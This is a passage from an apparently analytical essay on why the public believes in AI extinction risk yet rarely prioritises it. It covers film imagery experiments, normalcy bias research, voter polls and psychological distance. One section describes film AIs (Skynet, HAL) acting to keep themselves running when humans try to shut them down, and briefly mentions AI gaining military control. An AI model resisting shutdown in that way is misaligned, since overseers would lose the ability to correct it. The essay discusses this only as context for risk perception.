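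The result for science-fiction fans counts against the theory that films discredit the danger. When the researchers varied the order of the questions, the reminder strengthened the fans' opposition to autonomous weapons, although the theory implies it should have weakened their opposition. However, the fans were a small part of the sample, and researchers who look at several subgroups will sometimes find an effect by chance. Opposing a weapon is also different from believing in an AI catastrophe, since someone can object to a drone that picks its own targets without thinking it will turn on its makers.

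*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment from March 2020 that dealt more directly with catastrophe. The researchers gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI and randomly assigned them a text and pictures. The text said that AI could improve lives, that it brought many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", or both, and some people got no text. The pictures showed virtual assistants, real personal robots or menacing film machines (Skynet's logo, a Terminator robot and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film), and some people saw none. Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4.

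| What people read and saw | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| No text, any pictures or none | 2.50 |
| Benefits, any pictures or none | 2.59 |
| Dangers, any pictures or none | 2.41 |
| Both, any pictures or none | 2.55 |
| Benefits, with virtual assistants | 2.70 |
| Dangers, with film machines | 2.22 |

The film pictures made no clear difference by themselves, but when they accompanied the text about dangers, support was lower than in any other combination. Support averaged 2.41 among everyone who read that text, so those who read it with other pictures or none must have averaged about 2.5, the same as people who read no text. The warning therefore barely lowered support unless the film pictures appeared beside it. This suggests that the films did not make the warning look ridiculous, since that should have weakened its effect.

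This is some of the best evidence that films do not discredit warnings, but it is not very strong. Only about 140 people saw that combination, so their average is uncertain by about 0.15 in either direction. The lowest of sixteen averages will also usually be low partly by chance. Bingaman and colleagues measured support for AI, not belief that it could end humanity. Unpleasant pictures could make people like AI a little less even if they found both the warning and the Terminator silly.

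Films also present machines as characters with wishes and personalities, and some critics worry that everyday language about AI does something similar. For example, calling a model's false statement a "hallucination" may suggest that the model perceives things. In a 2026 experiment, Hou and colleagues compared humanlike and plainer versions of published articles about language models and about recommendation systems (software that suggests products or videos), and found that the humanlike wording made little difference to readers' views.

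Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including views on who is to blame for harms and whether AI will replace teachers. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no difference between the versions on 12 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, however, which are the subject of most current warnings, the data on loss of control were inconclusive. Participants read the texts only once, in a session averaging 38 minutes, so the experiment can't show what years of such language would do.

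People who read the separate packet on catastrophic risks tended to describe a chatbot in more humanlike terms afterwards. Fear of AI may therefore encourage people to talk about it as if it were a person, even if doing so does little to frighten them.

### What heavy viewers think

Surveys that compare heavy and light viewers of science fiction have had mixed results. Pintér (2026), in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of English-language research, describes a 2015 survey of 1,541 Americans by Liang and Lee. People who watched more science fiction were moderately more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences. Pintér also reports that, in Young and Carpenter's data, viewers of frightening series such as *The Terminator* opposed autonomous weapons more than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.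 This could be because the bleaker stories made viewers more wary or because wary people prefer bleaker stories.

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed the same Americans more than once during 2020, so they could see whose views changed. Watching science fiction predicted a change in support for AI only when combined with other habits. According to Pintér's summary, fans who followed technology news were more supportive, and fans who often talked about technology were less so. This design is better than a single survey, but some third factor could still explain both the viewing and the change.

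These studies measured general attitudes. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) measured something closer to belief in catastrophe. Its survey, in spring 2020, asked 1,222 Americans to tick what they thought AI could do, and about 19% ticked "take over the world". People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to tick it than anyone else, which fits neither theory.

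Nader and colleagues did find that people who considered entertainment about AI realistic were more likely to tick "take over the world" (24%) than those who considered it unrealistic (19%). The researchers reported the link as statistically significant, but a five-point gap between groups of 455 and 175 people could easily be chance. Their test may also have included people with no opinion, which would explain the result. Those who found the entertainment realistic were also much more optimistic about AI, so they may expect impressive machines in general, some of them friendly.

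Respondents found some science fiction more realistic than the rest. Of the people who rated the *Terminator* films, 35% called their portrayal of AI realistic and 49% unrealistic. For *Black Mirror*, a series set mostly in a world close to our own, 57% said realistic and 28% unrealistic. If science fiction discredits the risk, people may be less likely to dismiss a warning that reminds them of *Black Mirror* than one that reminds them of *Terminator*.

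Fiction could also make people readier to accept things that have never happened. In February 2024, 1,015 American adults answered an online survey about two technologies that nobody has built, mind uploading to computers and making other planets habitable. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely to support both. They were also slightly more likely to expect that people would make other planets habitable, apparently because they felt more immersed in what they watched. The most and least frequent viewers differed by only about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 3, and following science news made a bigger difference. Viewing had no reliable overall link with expecting mind uploading to happen. If fiction does make unprecedented events seem more likely, the effect looks small.

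Polish people's fears about AI resemble film plots. For a report on AI in popular culture, students at SWPS University analysed science-fiction films and series, and Ipsos interviewed 1,008 Poles in May 2023. The most common worries were that AI could take a human form (48%), become independent of humans (47%) and form close relationships with them (45%). The resemblance doesn't show that the worries came from films, because AI researchers also warn about systems that become independent of people, and somebody could have picked up that fear from the news. The fear of a human form is more likely to come from films, because serious warnings seldom depend on it.

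Comparing countries with different films might help answer the question. Pintér describes research by Curran and colleagues on press coverage of the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Chinese newspapers presented AlphaGo as a threat less than American ones did, which the researchers partly attributed to China's lack of a tradition of apocalyptic stories about AI. That would support the familiarity theory, but the Chinese and American press differ in many other ways.

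### Picturing a disaster without expecting it

Films could make a catastrophe easy to picture without making it seem likely, which might explain why the surveys disagree. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected.

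The students imagined bad futures easily. Fifty of the 60 mentioned science fiction unprompted, and about a third used a title as shorthand, such as "Like the Matrix!" One student admitted to being influenced by *The Terminator* without having seen it. Their good futures were mostly vague or limited to robots doing the housework. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap".

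Yet few students expected the bad futures to happen as the films show them. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, while six dismissed it entirely. Most of the others thought it contained some truth that film-makers had exaggerated, and they tended to put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few reacted against the films' gloom and became more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble film plots, but they did not test whether any student had done so. The sample was small, young and highly educated, and it excluded science and engineering students.

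These interviews support a mixture of the two theories, in which films help people picture the danger but also lead them to discount it because they expect films to exaggerate. That would explain why so few people call the risk impossible, and why reminders of films have so little effect on average, since people already have the films in mind and have already allowed for the exaggeration.

### Should warnings mention The Terminator?

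People who warn about AI have argued for years over whether to accept the comparison with *The Terminator*. "Every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it," Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute complains in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*. The institute now sponsors writing contests for stories in which AI turns out well. In 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk, because people who picture robots with guns and a time traveller will find the idea ridiculous. Yudkowsky and the podcaster Sam Harris also rejected the comparison in 2018.

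skluug, a pseudonymous writer on a forum for effective altruists, answered that the comparison is fair. People may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Those two premises explain both why the story works as fiction and why researchers worry. A speaker who says that the risk is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines killing everyone will confuse the audience or seem evasive. skluug also thinks it dishonest to deny a real likeness in order to avoid sounding silly. Time travel is absurd, but people who ask whether the film could come true are not asking about time travel.

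skluug adds that fiction can build public support, and cites the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how asteroid defence won funding. In that account a comet hit Jupiter, the news covered it, and the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* followed at about the time politicians gave their support. But the comet was a real event, so the films can't take all the credit, and according to skluug, Ord doubted that the success would carry over to other catastrophic risks. AI has had the films for over forty years, and skluug wonders how one of the most famous threats in fiction could remain so neglected in reality. The films may have helped make the risk believable, as the polls suggest it is, without making it a priority.

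Neither side has much experimental support. Piper's worry implies that film references make a warning less persuasive, but in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment they seemed to make it more persuasive. The August script that Engagious tested came close to following skluug's advice by including an admission that the risk sounds like Hollywood, but other parts of the script changed at the same time. Mentioning a film probably makes little difference to most listeners. Ridicule may matter more among officials and scientists, whom these experiments did not include.

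Other people can also use the comparison to avoid an argument. Pintér describes the researcher Jenny Kitzinger's idea of a "sci-fi alibi", in which scientists blame films for the public's fears about a technology so they don't have to answer them. A publication by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre wondering whether people would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. Young and Carpenter's results suggest that they would. Few of their respondents gave science fiction as a reason for opposing the weapons, and most raised moral or tactical objections.

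### Mistaken lessons from the films

Even if films make an AI catastrophe easier to believe in, they may lead people to expect the wrong kind. A common mistake is to think that AI would have to hate people to harm them. Javorsky and Harris blame Hollywood for this idea, but skluug points out that *The Terminator* doesn't support it. Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat, and in the second film it fights back when they try to shut it down. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL turns on the crew after they discuss disconnecting it. Both machines act to keep themselves running, which matches the concern about instrumental convergence fairly well. Hatred plays a larger part in *The Matrix*, where a machine compares humanity to a plague.

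Someone who expects malice may find a polite and helpful chatbot reassuring, although politeness shows little about how a system would behave if its goals conflicted with people's wishes. One member of Nader and colleagues' focus groups thought a doomsday was realistic but expected it to be an accident, caused by an AI that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another, perhaps while it was trying to optimise some product.

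Films also teach people to picture AI as robots. In Nader and colleagues' survey, 37% of respondents chose "robot" or something similar when asked to describe AI in one word. An AI system would not need a body to break into computers, move money or persuade people to act for it. People could also cause a catastrophe by using AI to design a pathogen. Someone who thinks of AI catastrophe as a robot uprising may tell a pollster that it is impossible without having considered these other routes. Armed machines could still play a part. skluug notes that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano counts control of the military among the kinds of influence that AI systems might gain.

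Perhaps the most misleading part of *The Terminator* is that humans have a chance. The film shows a roughly fair fight between Skynet and an organised resistance, and Skynet never does anything especially clever. skluug explains that there would be no film if people stood no chance, and concludes that the real danger might be "worse than Terminator". On this point, the needs of drama may make the danger look smaller than it would be. If so, viewers who assume that film-makers exaggerate for drama, as the students in Budapest did, are usually being sensible but would be wrong here to imagine something milder than the film.

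## Normalcy bias: accepting a warning and carrying on

A person can believe that AI might end humanity, without finding the idea absurd, and still change nothing about how she lives or votes. This is usually called normalcy bias. Disaster researchers developed the idea by studying people who had minutes, hours or days to escape a flood, storm or fire. Nobody knows when an AI catastrophe would happen, if it ever does, so applying their findings to opinion about AI requires some care.

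### From hearing a warning to acting on it

Suppose a radio station warns that the river near a woman's house will flood tonight. She has to hear the warning and understand it, and she may take "flood" to mean a wall of water or a wet lawn. Then she has to believe it, decide that it applies to her street, and choose what to do. Along the way she will probably phone her sister and look outside to see whether the neighbours are loading their cars.

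In *The Protective Action Decision Model*, Lindell and Perry (2012) describe this process as a series of questions. People ask whether there is a real threat, whether they need to protect themselves, what they could do, which option is best and whether they have to do it now. Anyone who can't answer one of these questions looks for more information and, if the warning was vague, may keep looking until it is too late to leave.

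Normalcy bias can affect several of the answers. Lindell and Perry cite research showing that people routinely try to keep seeing their surroundings as normal despite evidence to the contrary, which affects whether they think the threat is real. The woman may also accept that the river will flood but assume that the water will stop at the next street. Or she may believe the whole warning but put off leaving because it would ruin her evening. People often wait until the last minute to flee a hurricane, forgetting that bad weather and traffic will slow them down. A photograph of the rising river might persuade someone who doubts the flood, but it would do little for someone who believes the warning and is putting off leaving.

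Studies of real warnings, several of which Dynes and Quarantelli (1973) reviewed in *The Family and Community Context of Individual Reactions to Disaster*, show how much people rely on each other. In a study of 278 families in a Denver flood, 52% first heard the warning on radio or television, and two-thirds of those were with other family members at the time. In a flood study by the sociologist Thomas Drabek, only 9% of households tried to check the warning with officials. Most looked at whether friends, relatives and neighbours were leaving or staying, and tended to do the same.

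When Hurricane Carla approached Texas and Louisiana in 1961, more than half a million people left the coast, but 55% of the population stayed in their own areas despite four days of warning. Dynes and Quarantelli point out that people who stay through such threats usually prepare for them by building levees, boarding up houses or moving a shop's stock upstairs. We therefore can't tell from the 55% figure how many people showed normalcy bias by ignoring the warning.

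The attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 gave people far less time. In *How to Get Out Alive*, the journalist Ripley (2005) reports that nearly 900 survivors interviewed by a US government agency had waited six minutes on average before starting down the stairs, and at least 70% had talked to somebody first. About 1,000 people shut down their computers before leaving. Some of those who waited were disabled or helping colleagues, and many in the second tower were following instructions to stay put. Still, at least 135 people who could have reached an open stairwell in time never got out.

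The closest parallel to an AI warning is probably the message that people in Hawaii received on their phones in January 2018. It said that a ballistic missile was on its way, that they should take shelter immediately and that this was not a drill. No missile had ever hit Hawaii. The authorities took 38 minutes to announce that it was a false alarm. According to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, most of the people researchers later surveyed looked for more information instead of taking shelter at once. A University of Delaware researcher, who began interviewing people two days after the alert, found that the most common reaction was confusion and that almost nobody spoke of panic.

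DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019) recruited the survey respondents for *Death was not in the agenda for the day* through social media and email, so "most" may not hold for Hawaii as a whole. The people who hesitated turned out to be right, but they couldn't have known that, and hesitating might have killed them if the missile had been real.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

Popular accounts often say that about 80% of people show normalcy bias in a disaster, sometimes citing io9's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*. That article puts the figure at about 70% and names no study for it, but it lists *Time*, which published Ripley's article, among its sources. Ripley wrote that 10% to 15% of people caught in disasters stay calm and act quickly, another 15% or fewer become hysterical, and the vast majority do very little. The io9 figure may come from subtracting the first two groups, which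 leaves at least 70%.

The 80% probably comes from the British psychologist John Leach. The Week's *They lived to tell the tale*, an extract from a 2008 book by Ben Sherwood, describes Leach's "Theory of 10-80-10", in which about 10% of people handle a crisis calmly, 10% lose control and 80% are "stunned and bewildered". Ripley quotes that phrase from Leach's journal article *Why people 'freeze' in an emergency* (2004). Leach had analysed witness testimony, survivor debriefings and official reports on shipwrecks and air accidents. The article's abstract says that witnesses often mentioned freezing, but gives no percentage.

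The psychiatrist Tyhurst, who described the phases of people's reactions in *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster*, had earlier sorted people by how they behave when a sudden disaster strikes. Jones, Harris and colleagues, in *Military Psychiatry and Disasters*, give the proportions as 12% to 25% effective, 60% to 75% "dazed, stunned, and bewildered", and 10% to 25% highly agitated. Leach's wording is so similar that the 10-80-10 rule may be a rounded version of Tyhurst's proportions, though I can't rule out that Leach arrived at the rule independently.

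These figures all describe the first moments after a ship tilts or a plane catches fire. A passenger too stunned to move has not weighed a warning and decided that life will go on as before, so the 80% doesn't measure how many people would disregard a warning about AI. It may also be far too high for sudden disasters. Dynes and Quarantelli cite a study of a random sample of an area's residents, in which at most 14% may have shown the early stages of this dazed state. After one tornado, residents got at least two-thirds of 927 casualties to nearby hospitals within four hours, with almost no outside help.

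### Sensible checking and a circular label

Lindell, who studies how people respond to hazards, told Ripley that most people go their whole lives without a disaster, so the "most reasonable reaction" to the first sign of one is to doubt it. Someone who ran from the building at every fire alarm would be wrong nearly every time. Lindell and Perry also concluded that people respond badly to disasters more often from lack of information than from poor thinking. For example, officials may tell residents to boil their drinking water without mentioning the water they use for ice, coffee or brushing their teeth. Checking a warning takes time, but people who confirm it may be more likely to follow it, so some of what looks like denial may be a step towards acting.

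The label "normalcy bias" also doesn't explain why a family stayed at home if the only evidence for the bias is that they stayed. To show that a bias was at work, a researcher would need separate evidence, such as the family rating the danger lower than neutral observers with the same information did.

Yamori (2009) argues in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias* that the bias is not strong when people face an alert, but develops afterwards as they try to make sense of what happened. For example, a man who heard the siren, phoned his brother and watched the river for an hour without being able to decide what to do may say after the flood, "I never thought it would happen". Calling today's voters biased about AI has a similar problem. It judges them as if a catastrophe had already happened, but carrying on is the right response if the warnings are wrong.

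### Before and after a first disaster

The no-precedent discount is people's tendency to give an event less weight because nothing like it has happened. If the discount is real, people should behave differently after a first disaster, and research on insurance partly tests this.

California State University, Long Beach's *Risk Perception and the Psychological Dimensions of Disaster* summarises a 1992 study by Palm and Hodgson of Californians after an earthquake. People in the area it hit became more willing to buy earthquake insurance, but hearing about it did not make people elsewhere more likely to buy. For insurance, living through an earthquake seems to matter more than learning about one. A 2013 survey of European survivors by Knuth and colleagues found that people became more sensitive to the kind of disaster they had been through, whether fire, flood, earthquake or terrorism. Researchers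 don't know whether this carries over to other kinds. Manuel Chea, whom Ripley interviewed, left the World Trade Center at once and had previously escaped a house fire and several earthquakes, but that is a single case.

Experience can also reduce caution. Before the tsunami that struck Japan in March 2011, roughly 70% of Japanese residents surveyed by a researcher named Oki knew that a 10-foot (3-metre) tsunami was dangerous, and 60% said they would evacuate if one was coming, according to CBS News. A month after the disaster, the figures were 45% and 31%. Keio University's *Measuring the tremors of an earthquake-savvy public* (2016) attributes the fall to anchoring: next to a 40-metre wave, a 3-metre one seemed minor, although it can tear a house apart. Dynes and Quarantelli noticed that communities with a long history of disasters also tend strongly to play down the next one.

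A first serious AI accident might therefore do less to remove the discount than people expect. If it was small, the public might take it as the worst that AI can do, as people on flood plains do with recent floods. If it was enormous, later accidents might seem trivial. The insurance study also suggests that victims would change their behaviour more than people who saw the accident on the news. Engagious' focus groups, which had only heard about the Hugging Face incident, point the other way, but becoming more willing to believe in a risk is much easier than buying insurance against it.

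### A quarter of voters

The clearest American evidence that people can believe in the danger without making it a priority comes from a poll by the magazine The Argument. It surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, reported that 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, while 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely but did not list AI.

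These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top two issues. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of other voters (4 ÷ 73). So believers were barely more likely than anyone else to make AI a priority. Because the poll's figures are rounded, the true share among believers could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. But even at 11%, about nine in ten believers chose other issues, and many of the voters who did choose AI were presumably thinking of something other than extinction, such as jobs.

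The poll's headline said that these voters "don't care", which overstates the result, because some of them might rank AI third. A father with a sick child and rising rent may pick health care and the cost of living and still be quite frightened of AI.

Jain and a colleague argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. Jain compared it to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt the Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court did it in 2022. There is a hint of this in The Argument's poll, where voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. That could also reflect an old sympathy for factory workers, and neither result concerns extinction.

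The poll also came before the industry's warnings in September 2026 and five months before the November midterm elections. The 6% is therefore a baseline, and it can't show whether the warnings made AI a bigger issue for voters.

### Why believers leave AI off the list

Research on warnings suggests that we shouldn't expect much action on AI risk, even without normalcy bias. A voter who hears that AI could kill everyone and tries to check finds that experts disagree and her neighbours are calm. She has nowhere to evacuate to, and nobody can give her a date. Lindell and Perry note that procrastination is worst when there is no deadline, and give the example of a forecast of a 67% chance of a damaging earthquake within 30 years. People who receive such a forecast tend to follow the news passively until the threat is imminent or the disaster happens. They would probably respond to warnings about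 AI in the same way.

Normalcy bias would help explain this only if some people are especially inclined to expect life to go on as before. If so, believers who leave AI off their list should also neglect other warnings that they accept. In California, for instance, they should be less likely than other believers to store water for an earthquake. Nobody seems to have tested this. Until somebody does, the term "normalcy bias" describes the behaviour of the quarter of voters in Jain's poll, and of the family who stayed at home, without explaining it.

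A simpler possibility is that much of the belief is shallow. People may call extinction likely because a pollster asked, without having thought about it before or meaning much by it. The Americans in *Beliefs about the end of humanity* would have made preventing extinction the very highest priority at a chance of around 30%. "Likely", taken literally, means a higher chance than that, so voters who meant it literally and shared that threshold should have put AI at the top of their list. Almost none did, so either they meant something weaker or people don't apply their stated threshold when they choose issues. Shallow belief would also explain why believers ranked AI hardly more often than anyone else.

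Other worries may be more urgent. Keio University's account of the tsunami research uses the phrase "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people can only worry so much, so one concern crowds out another. This fits the most common objection Rethink Priorities recorded in 2023, that other problems matter more. But if believers were sincerely worried and just had more urgent concerns, they should still have put AI in second place noticeably more often than other voters did. The small gap in Jain's poll counts somewhat against this explanation, although rounding could be hiding a larger gap.

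Finally, people who accept a warning may reasonably think that one person can do little. SBCC Implementation Kits' *The Extended Parallel Process Model* sets out a health communication theory that a threat leads people to act only if they think they can act and that acting would work. *Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness* supports part of this with four rounds of telephone surveys between 1995 and 2012, each of 400 people living near a petrochemical plant. Their intentions to shelter indoors during a chemical release depended on their views of sheltering and of what others expected of them. How threatening they found the plant did not predict their intentions.

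Whether helplessness is a good reason for doing nothing depends on whom a person is trying to protect. Suppose a letter to a senator has a one in ten billion chance of preventing human extinction. The letter hardly makes the writer any safer, so if she cares only about her own survival, it isn't worth the postage. But with eight billion lives at stake, it saves 0.8 of a life on average, which easily justifies buying a stamp. The real chance could be far smaller, or zero, and nobody knows how to estimate it.

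Helplessness is also a better explanation for not writing letters than for not mentioning AI to a pollster, because naming an issue takes no effort. It could still affect AI's ranking if voters take "top issues" to mean the ones that will decide their vote, and see no difference between the candidates on AI.

| Explanation | What believers should do | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalcy bias | Neglect other warnings that they accept, and expect an ordinary future when asked to describe it | Believers' preparations for earthquakes, storms or fires, compared between those who rank AI and those who don't |
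| Shallow belief | Change their answer within weeks, and report little confidence in it | The same people's probabilities and confidence, asked twice |
| More urgent worries | Call AI very important when asked about it alone, rank it third or fourth, and move it up when other problems ease | A full ranking and separate ratings, repeated as prices and other news change |
| One person can do little | Support strict rules, and act when somebody offers them a step that would work | An experiment that tells a random half of believers about such a step |

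A single panel survey could collect most of this. It would ask the same few thousand people how likely extinction is, how sure they are, how important AI is on its own and where it ranks among a dozen issues. It would then offer half of them something easy and useful to do. Asking everyone again a month later would show which beliefs had lasted. If the beliefs lasted and the offer made no difference, even among people with no pressing troubles, normalcy bias would become a much more convincing explanation.

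## Psychological distance: a risk to others, later, elsewhere

A voter who thinks AI will probably end humanity may leave it off her list of issues because she imagines it happening in a few centuries, to people she will never meet. If psychological distance in time, place, people or likelihood explains why people do so little about AI, then making the danger feel closer should lead them to do more.

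### The theory and its replications

The best-known account of psychological distance is construal level theory, which the psychologists Trope and Liberman (2010) set out in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*. A construal is how a person represents something in her mind. The theory holds that people think about an event more abstractly the farther it is from their direct experience, whichever kind of distance is involved. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of smart clothes and the couple's love for each other, but the day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get to the ceremony.

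Trope and Liberman also claimed that the four distances are connected in people's minds and have similar effects on what people predict, prefer and do. Applied to a catastrophe, the argument is that the disaster feels remote, so people picture it vaguely, and the vague picture gives them little reason to worry or act. Any of these three steps could be wrong.

Psychologists have published hundreds of experiments on the theory. A 2015 review that pooled them found that distance had a medium-sized effect on both abstraction and behaviour. But studies that find no effect often go unpublished, and when other researchers corrected the same data for this kind of bias, the effect on abstraction shrank to nearly zero.

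Calderon and colleagues then ran a much larger test, with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions and a separate experiment for each kind of distance. Participants imagined a close or a distant case, then chose between two descriptions of everyday actions, an abstract one giving the purpose and a concrete one giving the steps. Locking a door, for example, could be described as securing the house or as putting a key in the lock. In the time experiment, people who imagined a distant case chose the abstract description for an average of 9.4 of 19 actions, and people who imagined a close one did so for 9.1. The difference was 0.08 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), compared with 0.92 in the 1998 study that the experiment repeated.

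Place and likelihood made even less difference. Distance from other people seemed to make thinking more concrete, the opposite of the prediction, but this effect disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the fact that the abstract descriptions sounded more positive. Participants clearly felt the difference between close and distant cases, so a failure to create a sense of distance doesn't explain the results. However, the participants were 22 years old on average, and all four experiments relied on one questionnaire because the other four measures the team had tried didn't work.

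This is strong evidence against the claim that distance makes people think more abstractly, but Calderon and colleagues didn't test whether distance reduces concern. People may care less about remote disasters for some other reason. Most of the research on that question concerns climate change, and *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a 2025 study of hikers affected by wildfires, summarises it. There is little evidence that making climate change feel closer works on its own, though many scholars recommend it. Much of the evidence that distance reduces concern is correlational, and the causation could run the other way, since people who already care about the climate are more likely to notice its effects nearby.

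YouGov's April 2023 poll on extinction suggests that the vagueness of a risk can affect concern even when its distance stays the same. Early in the poll, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. When YouGov later asked about particular causes, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. A nuclear war is no closer than extinction in general, but it is much easier to picture.

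### Other people

Surveys regularly find that people think AI is more dangerous for others than for themselves. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison report, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 American adults in October 2025 how risky AI would be for society, for the average American and for them personally. They asked separately about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or music. Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) reports answers to a similar question, asked in February 2026, about AI's impact over the next 20 years. In 2023 Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) asked Americans whether AI might be harmful to various groups.

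| Question | Society | Americans | Oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI is very or extremely risky (Eom and colleagues) | 40% | 32% | 23% |
| AI in general is risky, top two of five answers (Eom and colleagues) | 49% | 35% | 24% |
| AI's impact will be negative (Pew Research Center) | 40% | not asked | 31% |
| AI may be harmful (Anthis and colleagues) | not asked | 70% | 59% |

These gaps don't have to come from a bias. Suppose one worker in twenty will lose their job to AI. That would be a serious problem for society, but any given worker would have only a 5% chance of losing their job. Most people can even be right that they face less risk than the average American. If one person in ten has a 50% chance of harm and the other nine have a 2% chance, the average is 6.8%, and nine out of ten people are below it.

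Distance also doesn't explain the answers about benefits very well. In the Wisconsin survey, 25% expected AI to be highly beneficial for them personally, 26% for society and 23% for the average American. In Pew's survey, 23% expected a positive impact on themselves and 16% expected one on society. If distance made all of AI's effects seem weaker, harms to oneself should have stood out as much as benefits to oneself. The pattern looks more like ordinary optimism about one's own life.

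Extinction would kill the respondent too, so she can't reasonably think it threatens humanity but not her. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of AI ending humanity by 2050, and otherwise expects to live until then, she should put her own chance of being killed by AI at 10% or more. The only good reason for a lower figure is that she might die of something else first. She could reasonably put her own risk below the chance of a catastrophe that killed a third of humanity, because she might survive it.

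None of the three surveys asked about extinction. Eom and colleagues introduced AI with examples such as self-driving cars, photo applications and film recommendations, so respondents were probably thinking about jobs, privacy or accidents. To find out whether people exempt themselves from a catastrophe, a pollster would need to ask how likely AI is to end humanity by some date and how likely it is to kill the respondent by the same date. A healthy respondent who gave a lower answer to the second question would be showing an unjustified distance effect, because an AI that ended humanity would kill them too.

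### Time

People expect the end of humanity to be far off. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 18% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, from any cause, and 51% thought so about the next thousand years. Another 16% were unsure about the first period and 19% about the second. The two answers are compatible because small risks add up over time. At 0.7% per decade, the chance over a thousand years is 1 − 0.993^100, or about 50%.

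Younger Americans were much more likely than older ones to expect extinction within ten years, but the difference was smaller over longer periods. They were more concerned about it too, with 62% of under-30s at least somewhat concerned, compared with 29% of those aged 65 or over. This fits the idea that people worry more about a risk they expect sooner. But the age gap in concern was wider than the gap in perceived likelihood, so something other than the expected date must also have contributed.

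The most detailed answers about when people expect AI developments come from Sweden. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 people from a random sample between June and October 2024, asking whether AI would lead to each of several developments and, if so, when. One was superintelligent machines beyond human control, which would not necessarily be a catastrophe.

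| Expected result of AI | Within 10 years | In 11–20 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 21.2% | 4.1% | 17.4% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 59.1% |
| Uncontrollable superintelligence | 9.5% | 13.7% | 10.8% | 66.1% |

Of the Swedes who expected mass unemployment, 68% thought it would come within ten years, compared with only 28% of those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence. So even those who believed in loss of control tended to expect it later than job losses.

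Expecting advanced AI to arrive later wasn't necessarily a bias, because experts did too. In the large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, about 25 years away. AI has improved quickly since then, and people might now give earlier dates. Some Swedish respondents also seem to have answered casually. More of them expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected computers that could do every job as well as a person (28%), although a superintelligence could presumably do people's jobs at least as well as they do.

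Older Swedes who expected uncontrollable superintelligence tended to expect it slightly sooner than younger ones did, but older Americans worry less than younger ones about AI ending humanity. If both patterns hold in both countries, a feeling that the danger is far away can't explain why older people worry less.

Americans may expect advanced AI much sooner than Swedes do. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) say that the American public expects superintelligence within two to five years. This suggests that many Americans expect powerful AI in their own lifetimes, though not necessarily a catastrophe. In Elon University's *Poll*, Americans expected AI to do more harm than good over the next ten years to each of 12 human capacities, such as social and emotional intelligence.

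These polls show when people expect things to happen, but not whether the date affects how much they care. To test that, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to be told that experts fear a catastrophe within five, 25 or 100 years, then compare how concerned each group is.

### Place and likelihood

There is less evidence about distance in place, perhaps because it matters less for AI than for floods or climate change. A chatbot works as well in Ohio as in California, and extinction would affect people everywhere. Place would matter more in a smaller catastrophe, such as an engineered pathogen that spread mainly in one region. The 70% of Americans who told Anthis and colleagues that AI might harm people in the USA evidently didn't think it would harm only people abroad. Slightly more (75%) thought it might harm future generations.

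Likelihood is an awkward kind of psychological distance, because a person who thinks a disaster is very unlikely has a good reason to worry about it less, and her lack of concern doesn't need a psychological explanation. Psychological distance is more useful for explaining why an event feels unreal to someone who accepts that it is likely, as may be true of Jain's voters.

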